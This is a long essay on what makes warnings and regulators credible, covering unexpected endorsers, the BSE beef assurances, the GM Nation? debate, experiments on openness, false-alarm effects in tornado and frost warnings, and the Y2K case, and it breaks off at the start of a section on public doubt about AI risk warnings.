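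Baxter-King and colleagues conclude that information is safer than endorsement. In one experiment in autumn 2022, a short text about an expected winter surge and the benefits of boosters raised vaccinated adults' intentions to get a booster by 8.3 points and parents' intentions to get one for their vaccinated children by 16.2 points, with little difference between the parties. In three other experiments, information had no significant effect.

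The comparison isn't entirely fair to the endorsers, because the booster text went to people who had already accepted a full course of the vaccine, while the endorsements in April 2021 went to people who had refused or put off their first dose. The booster text also named doctors, researchers and the CDC as its sources, so it wasn't information without a messenger. Another of the experiments found an effect from an expected source. Adding only the words "Following CDC recommendations" to one of three options on wearing masks raised support for that option by 6 points. The increase was about as large among Republicans as among Democrats, in a year when few Republicans thought the CDC was doing a good job.

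### What happens to the speaker

An unexpected messenger has to disagree with the audience without losing its respect, and the audience can always think less of the messenger instead of changing its mind. Conservative Catholics seem to have done this with the Pope, and Republican voters in South Carolina did it with Inglis. His defeat is evidence of his sincerity to everybody else, but it may also have discouraged other Republican politicians from speaking out.

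An unexpected speaker should also become less persuasive as he repeats his message. The first time a Republican congressman warns about the climate, his voters know that he is taking a risk. Once he has given speeches for ten years and taken a job with a climate campaign, they will think of him as a campaigner who used to be in Congress, and he will have something to gain by warning them. Similarly, the engineer in the village would be most convincing on the day he spoke out, and less so once he had written a book about it. No experiment described here ran long enough to test this.

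Voters may feel freer to accept a view as more politicians from their party endorse it. A single Republican who accepts climate science can look like a crank or a traitor, but if fifty do, other Republicans can agree without feeling that they have changed sides. Each new speaker would be less surprising and risk less by speaking, yet might make the view more acceptable. Researchers could test whether this acceptability matters more than surprise and personal risk by varying how many politicians break with their party and following the same voters for about a year instead of questioning them once.

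A campaign that uses unexpected messengers would still need to find the speakers and someone willing to pay for them. After their trial, Larsen and colleagues talked to social media and pharmaceutical companies about a larger campaign in which Trump would promote booster doses. The companies were very hesitant to put him in their advertisements.

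## Can openness and public consultation restore trust in regulators?

A regulator can't rely on unexpected speakers for long, because people eventually judge it by what it does. After a scandal, officials usually promise to be more open and to consult the public. How much this can achieve depends partly on how easily trust returns once it is lost.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust builds slowly but that a single mishap can destroy it. His evidence was a study in which people read 45 statements describing good or bad management of a nuclear power plant, such as careful or poor record keeping, and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the managers.

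Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report that on a scale from −7 to 7, bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 and good news raised it by an average of 3.07. Falsified records lowered trust the most. News that a local board had the authority to close the plant raised trust more than any other good news, including regular public hearings.

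A gap like this can arise even if people aren't biased against good news. They expect a nuclear plant to keep proper records, so they learn little from hearing that it does. In an invented example, a villager is 90% sure that the health agency is honest. She thinks an honest agency has a 1% chance of a scandal in any year, and a dishonest one a 20% chance. A quiet year would make her 92% sure the agency is honest, and a scandal would leave her only 31% sure. But by her own estimates a quiet year is about 33 times as likely as a scandal, so the possible gain and loss in trust cancel out on average. A single event can therefore lower trust more than it can raise it, without trust declining over time.

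Slovic's choice of industry also mattered, because many people already disliked nuclear power. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about good and bad events involving GM food. Bad events again had more effect overall, but people with firm views for or against GM food mostly interpreted the events to fit those views. Bad events also had more effect on undecided people, which is a problem for regulators because they have the best chance of winning over this group.

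White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, compared single events with policies, which cover many events. In their new study of nuclear power, news changed trust by the following amounts, on a scale that allowed a maximum of 3 in either direction:

| Type of news | Gain from good news | Loss from bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
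| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

Bad events lowered trust almost twice as much as good events raised it, but good and bad policies had equally large effects. Slovic's own data show a weaker version of this pattern. When White and Eiser asked about the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed more favourably, good policies had a greater effect than bad ones.

Eiser and White therefore advise regulators to announce policies that constrain their future behaviour instead of advertising particular successes. That seems sensible, but participants in these studies had no reason to doubt that the policies were real. A villager who distrusts the phone company may assume that it won't follow its new safety policy.

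The participants were also predicting their reactions to imaginary news, and real news may change people less. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 km from a British nuclear plant shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and questioned them again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones well.

### Assurances about beef

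Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. The government destroyed infected animals, banned the feed it thought had spread the disease, and kept the organs most likely to carry it out of human food. It also repeatedly told people that beef was safe.

In 1990 scientists found a disease similar to BSE in a cat, which suggested that BSE could jump between species, and people bought less beef. That May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, handed his young daughter a hamburger, a gesture the Los Angeles Times still mentioned ten years later in *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, he told MPs on 17 May that British beef could be "eaten safely by everyone", including children. He described the precautions, but he also complained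 about alarmist reporting and said broadcasters should not present critics as experts unless they had published their evidence and sent it to the government's scientific committee.

Beef consumption recovered in the early 1990s. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) describes how the government still insisted in 1995 that there was no risk, while journalists were reporting that BSE might have caused possible cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a similar illness in humans. Beef consumption fell by 40% after ministers announced on 20 March 1996 that ten young people had a new form of the disease and had probably caught it from BSE.

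By the time the official BSE Inquiry (2000) reported, more than 80 people had died or were dying. It found that the government had not lied. Officials believed that the risk to humans was remote and were anxious to prevent an overreaction, so they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. Some of their statements did not explain that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. The inquiry concluded that this gave people the impression that they could not catch BSE, and was an important reason they felt betrayed in 1996.

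Officials and the public had also understood the word "safe" differently. In Farmers Weekly's *Safe beef ‘did not mean zero risk’* (1998), the former chief medical officer Kenneth Calman explains that he had meant a negligible risk, just as someone called a safe driver may still have an accident. Calman's usage is reasonable, but a parent who had just watched a minister offer his daughter a hamburger was unlikely to understand the word that way.

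In 1990, ministers could truthfully have said that they thought the risk from BSE was small, but that nobody could rule it out, so they were removing the offal. Saying so would probably have reduced farmers' sales. Nobody can know whether it would have preserved trust in 1996, but people would at least have had less reason to feel misled. Instead, officials worried at every stage about causing alarm. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that scientific committees had repeatedly toned down their assessments for this reason.

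The damage spread to other hazards. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) reports that people in discussion groups about GM food kept bringing up BSE. They treated the phrase "no scientific evidence of harm" with scepticism and even derision.

In 2000 a new Food Standards Agency took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which had also promoted farming. Just Food describes the agency as a response to BSE. The BSE Inquiry later found that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, so the agency's independence addressed the public's suspicions more than the inquiry's findings.

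Trust did recover at about this time. James and Marks used the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys to measure British confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. Confidence fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, then rose to 50% in 2002. This 16-point rise in three years suggests that lost trust does not always return slowly.

The available evidence is too weak to credit the agency with much of the rise in trust. Trust rose in industry and universities as well as in government, and news coverage of GM food became more positive after 1999. The 1996 survey also took place after the BSE announcement, so it can't show how much trust people had already lost.

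### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003 the government sponsored a national debate called GM Nation? on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially in Britain. An independent board ran it, and anyone could take part. McCarthy, writing in the New Zealand Herald, reports 675 public meetings in six weeks, while the Open University gives estimates of 400 to 700. About 37,000 people returned feedback forms.

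GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*, a campaign group's copy of a BBC story, reports that more than half of the participants in the debate thought Britain should not introduce GM crops under any circumstances. But people who spend an evening discussing GM crops are likely to have strong views about them, so the researchers evaluating the debate commissioned a survey straight afterwards. Ipsos' *GM Food* describes this survey, in which interviewers questioned a representative sample of 1,363 people in their homes. According to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, 36% of respondents opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither.

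The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because someone can oppose GM food without wanting to ban the crops for ever. Still, the evaluators concluded that the debate had exaggerated the strength of opposition, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The debate was right about the overall direction of opinion, since opponents outnumbered supporters by almost three to one in the survey too. In the survey, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. But 56% thought GM crops could benefit developing countries, so many people evidently had mixed feelings that a count of feedback forms would miss.

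The organisers had anticipated part of this problem and set up ten small groups of people who knew little about GM crops and had not been involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the debate. The members became more sceptical as they learned more, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*. This suggests that consultation may not make people accept a technology, as some officials hope, though ten groups are a small sample.

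It is much less clear whether the debate changed anyone's trust. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) reports that participants distrusted the government and multinational companies, and suspected that ministers had already decided and were using the debate as "camouflage". Those suspicions may have brought people to the meetings. A national survey could not have detected a change among the participants either. If taking part had raised the trust of all 37,000 by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average for a country of almost 60 million would have risen by about a hundredth of a point.

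The government also gave people reasons to be suspicious. Michael Meacher, who was environment minister until that June, told the Open University that the government had underfunded the debate because it didn't want too many people to join in. The evaluators thought ministers' actions and statements at the time might have damaged its credibility. In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize, with conditions, but rejected two other GM crops. The maker soon withdrew the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

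People want officials to consult them. Poortinga and Pidgeon's respondents considered public consultation particularly important for maintaining trust in the regulation of GM crops, along with labelling, a test to detect GM produce, and making companies liable for damage. The other three measures would all have required someone to act. The GM Nation? debate gave participants no power over the decision, unlike the local board in Slovic's study, which could close the plant. Earle and Siegrist's American respondents also judged officials by what they decided about natural resources rather than by whether they had consulted anyone.

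Consultation can also mislead officials about public distrust. In *Social Divisions of Trust*, Taylor-Gooby found that scepticism about officials went with lower trust among more privileged people, but with higher trust among working-class and less educated people. He warns that public debates may give too much weight to the groups most prominent in them. If mostly well-educated people attend the meetings, officials may wrongly conclude that all sceptics distrust them.

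### Experiments on openness

Regulators may have three different aims in being open, which studies often confuse. They may want people to trust them, to accept a hazard or a vaccine, or to have well-placed trust, meaning that people rely on regulators who deserve it and not on those who don't. The assurances about beef seem to have increased acceptance for a few years, but they did so by encouraging people to trust statements that were less reliable than they sounded.

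Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read facts and figures on subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the information was. People noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source, and mostly when the experimenters expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. Perhaps people take a range as a sign that somebody has measured the uncertainty, but hear a phrase such as "somewhat higher or lower" as an excuse.

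Regulators can probably admit uncertainty without losing much trust, but they may not gain any. Bearth and Siegrist (2022), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, found little evidence that being open about scientific uncertainty increases trust in experts.

John Kerr and colleagues (2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks as well as benefits and described the quality of the evidence. In an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, British participants trusted both kinds of message equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated after reading either. In another on nuclear power, participants trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. In both experiments, people who began with negative or neutral views found the balanced message more trustworthy, and these are usually the people a regulator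 most needs to reach.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) found the same conflict between trust and acceptance in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. They compared vague information about a COVID-19 vaccine with frank information about its good or bad features. Frank information about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase willingness, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. If this holds outside the experiments, authorities that stay vague lose trust without persuading more people to take the vaccine.

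In 2025 the philosopher Byron Hyde argued that openness increases trust when the news is good and reduces it when the news is bad, so an institution that cared only about trust would do best to lie about bad news. He doesn't recommend lying. He thinks people lose trust when they learn about mistakes because they have an idealised picture of science, and that education should replace it with a more realistic one.

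Hyde and Petersen may both be right, because they make different comparisons. Petersen's participants knew they were reading about a vaccine, so they could notice when the authorities were being vague. People who don't know there is any bad news can't notice that someone has withheld it. Bearth and Siegrist cite a study of this kind, in which hearing about the risks of nanotechnology reduced people's trust in industry leaders.

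Hiding bad news is also risky, and an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show the eventual result. Suppose the health agency learns that the mast exceeded the legal limit for an afternoon, and trust in the agency stands at 60 out of 100. If it tells the village, trust falls to 55. If it says nothing, trust stays at 60 unless the local paper finds out, in which case it falls to 20. Silence then loses more trust on average whenever the chance of discovery is above one in eight. With BSE the truth was almost bound to come out, because people were falling ill. An agency with a better chance of keeping its secret might end up with more trust by staying silent, which is a good reason not to judge agencies by how much people trust them.

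Some kinds of openness don't require bad news. *Open and transparent research practices and public perceptions of the trustworthiness*, by Landrum, Hilgard and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people who read that the GM industry used open research practices found both companies and universities more trustworthy, though they still rated universities higher. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work helped build trust in the people managing them.

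Listening to residents may also help. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about an agency that either responded to residents' concerns or ignored them. Readers saw more risk when the story described an angry, distrustful meeting, even though the information about the risk was the same. In the third experiment, on a chemical spill, the agency's behaviour and the residents' anger affected perceived risk, while the seriousness of the spill made very little difference. This comparison depends on how large the experimenters made each difference, but it suggests that officials who treat residents rudely can undermine a good risk assessment.

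### Should regulators want more trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC that institutions should aim to be trustworthy, and to let people check that they are, rather than aim for more trust. Trusting a dishonest regulator is as much of a mistake as distrusting an honest one, so a rise in trust is an improvement only if the regulator deserves it.

O'Neill was also sceptical about transparency. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that an institution can publish a great deal and still deceive people. Officials who know that everything they write will become public may write more evasively. Publishing more documents also does little for people who can't assess them. In the village, the phone company would do more for well-placed trust by putting a meter outside the school and letting the residents' group choose an engineer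 to test it than by publishing 400 pages of measurements that nobody reads.

Bearth and Siegrist question whether low trust is a defect. They think many officials have replaced the old idea that the public lacks knowledge with the idea that it lacks trust, a "trust deficit model". Both ideas rest on the assumption that experts know how much risk the public ought to see and whom it ought to believe. The surveys Bearth and Siegrist cite don't show a general collapse in trust. American confidence in scientists was stable, for example, and in a Pew Research Center study, trust had declined less than people believed.

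They add that fear of losing trust can distort decisions. After the Fukushima accident, German politicians turned against nuclear power partly because they feared losing voters' trust just before an election. Trust can also make people careless. Bearth and Siegrist cite a review of studies on natural hazards such as floods, which found that people who trusted the authorities more were less willing to take precautions themselves.

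These are good reasons not to treat trust as a score to maximise. But Bearth and Siegrist go too far in doubting who can decide which sources deserve trust, if they mean that nobody ever can. By 1996, for example, it was clear that people had relied too much on the assurances about beef. Average trust can also stay stable while trust in particular institutions falls sharply, as the collapse of Democrats' trust in the CDC has since shown.

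Regulators' conduct may matter more than their reputation for honesty. In *Consumer Evaluations of Food Risk Management Quality in Europe*, van Kleef, Houghton and colleagues (2007) surveyed 2,533 people in five countries. People thought better of food authorities that acted early to protect consumers, and worse of those that were secretive and only reacted to problems. Trust in the authorities' honesty made no significant difference to these opinions. This fits O'Neill's advice and the idea that a good record produces confidence, but it is only one survey.

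Researchers could test whether openness produces well-placed trust by adapting the experiment in which Twyman and colleagues gave students an accurate adviser and an inaccurate one. Participants would deal with a careful regulator and a careless one, and both would publish their records in only some versions of the experiment. If openness works as O'Neill hopes, publishing the records should raise trust in the careful regulator and lower it in the careless one. Average trust might not change, in which case researchers who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that openness had failed.

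## Does warning of catastrophe cost the warner credibility?

British ministers played down BSE partly because they feared an overreaction. People who do warn the public fear instead that they will seem alarmist and be ignored next time.

"Alarmist" can mean at least three things. Suppose a mast went up in a village some years ago, against the advice of the residents' group. One villager calls the group alarmist because its leaflet showed a child in a hospital bed. Another calls it alarmist because it predicted a cluster of cancers by 2020, and none appeared. A third calls it alarmist because it warned of a small chance that the mast would fall on the school in a storm, and the mast is still standing.

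The photograph is a matter of tone and could have accompanied an accurate claim. The cancer prediction was wrong. The storm warning may have been right, because a mast with a 2% chance of falling will usually stay up.

### Frightening messages

The best-known evidence against frightening messages comes from two small experiments. *Apocalypse Soon* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) argued that dire messages about global warming threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting global warming. In the first experiment, 97 students read a news article about global warming. For half of them it ended with apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half with possible solutions (Association for Psychological Science, *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*). Those who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

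Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences about justice either prevailing or failing, a task meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world. They then watched frightening videos about the climate. Those whose belief had been strengthened were 29% more sceptical and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

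With about 22 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect only very large effects. Everyone in the second experiment also watched the frightening videos, so it compared audiences rather than messages. Even the first experiment may not have tested fear. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) describes both original messages as dire, with the difference being whether the problem seemed solvable. If the result holds, it is a reason to avoid making the problem seem hopeless. Willer and Feinberg, who both worked on the 2021 paper, called their original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in 2011.

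In 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported from two studies of climate images that frightening pictures caught people's attention but seldom made them feel personally involved. Images connected with everyday concerns were better at making people feel involved.

In a much larger test, the effect of a frightening message depended on the outcome measured and the audience. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The frightening message increased willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But it seemed to reduce the effort people put into a tedious task, checking rows of numbers, even though each page they finished funded a real tree. It also lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate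 change was weak or moderate. Making climate change feel closer to home raised belief the most, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

In an article for Resilience, members of the team compared their findings to the behavior of someone who posts catastrophic memes and does nothing else. That comparison goes further than the tree-planting result supports. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so some participants may just have run out of patience.

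Other tests suggest that alarming language often makes little difference. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* gave some of its 10,527 participants the usual message that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis, and this addition neither helped nor hurt. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, repeated a 2018 experiment in which a threatening message had made people see more risk and want to take part in activism. Those effects did not appear the second time, according to *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

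These studies mostly measured what people thought about the climate and what they were willing to do. They are good evidence that fear is an unreliable way to persuade people, but they provide little evidence on whether audiences think less of the person who frightened them. The 27-country test comes closest. People who thought scientists were exaggerating should have been less persuaded by the crisis message, but they weren't.

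### Predictions with a date

Audiences can easily tell when a prediction with a date has failed. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now*. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary of their work, reports that they collected 79 such predictions going back to 1970, and that 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020. All 48 were wrong, and Fischbeck complains that many of them were made without acknowledging any uncertainty about the date.

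All 48 forecasts failed partly because of their subject. As Rode and Fischbeck point out, people only ever observe apocalyptic forecasts when they fail. The record also looks worse the more confident the forecasters were. If the forecasts were independent and each gave a 5% chance of catastrophe, there would be a 9% chance that none came true. If each gave a 50% chance, the probability would be about one in 280 trillion.

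The forecasts that reach most people are probably overconfident. Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people did. Careful scientists may therefore lose credibility over predictions they never made, because people may remember hearing that the Arctic ice would be gone by now but not who said it.

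A failed prediction probably reduces the forecaster's credibility, but Rode and Fischbeck studied the forecasts and their reach, not how much trust audiences lost. Some forecasters keep much of their standing after a failure. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not come, but he remained a prominent voice on the environment and won a MacArthur Fellowship, often called a "genius grant", in 1990.

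Rode recommends making small, short-term predictions first, so that people have a reason to believe the big ones. In the TCC model, confidence develops this way, through a record that people can check. This advice is less useful to someone who thinks the catastrophe is close, or whose small predictions would be about something quite different.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not occur. Some false alarms are mistakes, but even a good warner will issue many false alarms.

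Suppose the village is beside a river. Moving furniture upstairs and putting out sandbags costs a household £1,000 and prevents £20,000 of damage if the river floods. Protection is worth paying for whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, since 5% of £20,000 is £1,000.

Now suppose a forecaster warns the village on ten occasions, each with a 10% chance of a flood. A household that always protects itself spends £10,000, while one that never does loses £20,000 on average. The forecaster is right to warn them every time. Yet on average, nine of the ten warnings will not be followed by a flood, and there is a 35% chance that none of them will be.

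One false alarm is hardly any evidence against a forecaster who warns of floods, though a long run of them is. Suppose villagers think she is equally likely to be careful, and warn them when the chance of a flood is 10%, or to be an alarmist, and warn them when it is only 1%. After one false alarm, they should think there is a 48% chance that she is careful. After ten in a row, that should fall to 28%. If a flood follows her first warning, it should rise to 91%. Real villagers may judge her more harshly, since bad news tends to lower trust more than good news raises it.

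Stating the probability changes what counts as an error. A forecaster who says "the river will flood tonight" whenever the chance is 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten. If she gives the probability instead, a dry night does not contradict her. To judge her accuracy, the villagers would have to check whether floods followed about a tenth of many such warnings. Fifty warnings without a flood would be a good reason to think she was exaggerating, because the chance of that is only 0.5% if her figure is right.

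However, a careless forecaster can also avoid blame by giving a probability, at least until there are enough warnings to compare with what happened. There can never be enough for a disaster that can happen only once, such as human extinction from AI.

### Tornado warnings

Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, so they are a good place to look for a loss of credibility. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) gives the false alarm rate as 74% over five years.

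*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes in different areas of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a similar tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The obvious explanation is that people in those areas had stopped taking shelter, though casualty figures don't record what the victims thought of the warnings.

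Trainor and colleagues surveyed 804 households by telephone soon after 17 weather events, mostly tornadoes, between 2008 and 2010. They estimated that people in counties with a false alarm rate 10 percentage points higher had 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

People didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had had. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true rate was above 50% in most areas. After the researchers accounted for other factors, the true rate did not predict the perceived rate, and the perceived rate did not predict whether people acted. People with more trust in their local weather forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

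False alarms may affect people who don't keep count of them, but the result could also come from the sample, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution. The false alarm rate is calculated by county, so the 804 households provide only about 17 different rates to compare. The events ranged from violent tornadoes to warnings with no tornado, which could easily affect who took shelter. Only 11% of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

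*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual false alarm rate in the southeastern United States did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who pay attention to warnings notice more of the false ones.

Respondents in the survey by Trainor and colleagues also disagreed about what a false alarm is. To 41%, it was a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, in some cases because they believed the forecasters were lying. People who hold the first view would forgive a forecaster whose flood warnings were followed by nine dry nights, but people who hold the second might not.

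Forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting until they are more certain, but then they miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters had made this change by 2017, and Simmons saw merit in it. But in their own study, he and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had roughly equal effects on casualties, and concluded that exchanging one for the other would not save lives.

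### Salt on icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, avoided the problems of comparing counties by controlling the false alarms in an experiment. They had 354 students play a company that had to keep a town's roads free of ice for 60 nights, 18 of which had frost. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt them before a frost cost $5,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. The experimenters varied how high that chance had to be before a computer aid advised the students to salt.

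| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust in forecasts (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance or more | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% chance or more | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% chance or more | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% chance or more | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 |

More false alarms reduced trust, and students were randomly assigned to receive more or fewer of them, so this is the clearest evidence that false alarms reduce a warner's credibility. *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 points, or a little under half a standard deviation. But even the most cautious aid was wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how much people would trust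 a warner who was usually right.

Trust in an aid also did not match its usefulness. The aid with the fewest false alarms got the highest trust rating, but it missed 11 of the 18 frosts, and its advice influenced the students no more than if they had never seen it.

Some students also saw the probability of frost each night. This raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74 and reduced the expected cost of a decision by $50. The most effective reduction in false alarms saved $44. Giving the probability seems at least as good as issuing fewer warnings, and it doesn't involve missing any frosts.

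Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, found something similar in a game that didn't involve weather. Students could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, and others saw only advice to pay or not to pay. Those who saw the probability were more likely to pay when that was the right choice. The cry-wolf effect was stronger with plain advice, even though the experimenters advised paying only when the chance of a loss was at least 75%. Combining the advice with the probability kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining the method behind the advice was not as effective as giving the probability.

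Stating a probability may work least well for unlikely disasters. In an earlier version of the salting task, salting made sense once the chance of frost reached 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. Many of them seem to have thought that a chance of about 20% was too small to act on. Similarly, a villager who hears of a 10% chance of a flood may think the forecaster is honest and still not move the furniture.

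### When the precautions work

A warning can also seem mistaken because people acted on it. Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have read the year 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s specialists warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and hospitals. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the problem had never been real.

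The quiet New Year was poor evidence that the danger had never been real. Someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, and a 95% chance that the repairs would prevent serious trouble if it was, should have lowered her estimate of the danger only from 50% to 49%.

Sceptics of the warnings about the year 2000 computer bug pointed out that Italy, for example, had prepared much less than Britain or the United States and also had few problems. Part of the reason may be that software companies had already fixed products they sold everywhere. The comparison suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but the bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield that had not been properly repaired miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

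People still mention the year 2000 problem as a case of crying wolf, but that reputation doesn't measure how much trust the specialists lost. They could have protected their credibility better by publicising the tests in which they set clocks forward and systems failed. A flood forecaster has no comparable way to show people the flooding that sandbags prevented.

Failing to warn of a disaster can be worse for a warner than raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* contrasts a volcanic evacuation in 1976, which later observers considered justified although no eruption followed, with the lasting criticism of failures to warn before eruptions in Japan in 2014 and New Zealand in 2019. These are only a few cases, and the evacuees may have judged the 1976 evacuation more harshly at the time than later observers did. The paper suggests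 presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, which people don't consider wrong just because no fire follows.

### Which warnings carry a measured cost?

Researchers have measured a loss of credibility only for repeated false alarms, and in the best experiment the loss was moderate. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms may also affect behaviour and even lead to deaths, but the studies disagree. Failed predictions with a date probably reduce credibility too, especially when the forecaster sounded certain, though nobody has measured this effect nearly as well. A frightening tone can discourage some people from acting, but there is little evidence that it makes them distrust the speaker.

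People who warn of an unlikely catastrophe risk their credibility more by sounding certain than by sounding alarming. Giving a probability would protect their reputation if nothing happened, but it might persuade fewer people to take precautions.

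## Why are AI companies and AI safety campaigners doubted when they warn of danger?

People who warn about AI already have a worried audience, at least in the United States. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, 38% were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

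Roser takes the combined 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is such a risk. That seems reasonable, though someone can be somewhat concerned about a risk they put at one in a thousand. The same poll found much more worry about people using AI to harm others, according to a Quinnipiac computer scientist commenting in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

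People are worried about AI, so nobody can cite a lack of concern as evidence that the warnings have failed. But people may have learned to worry from films, the news or their own jobs, so their concern doesn't show that the warnings worked.

Trust is much less common than concern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans have at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the 2023 and 2024 figures. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The question covered any business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries that asked about AI developers specifically. It found that 42%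 thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Concern about AI ending humanity is also becoming partisan in the United States. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45% to 44%). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. His position may have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried, but they are still about as worried as they were in 2023.

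### The charge of marketing

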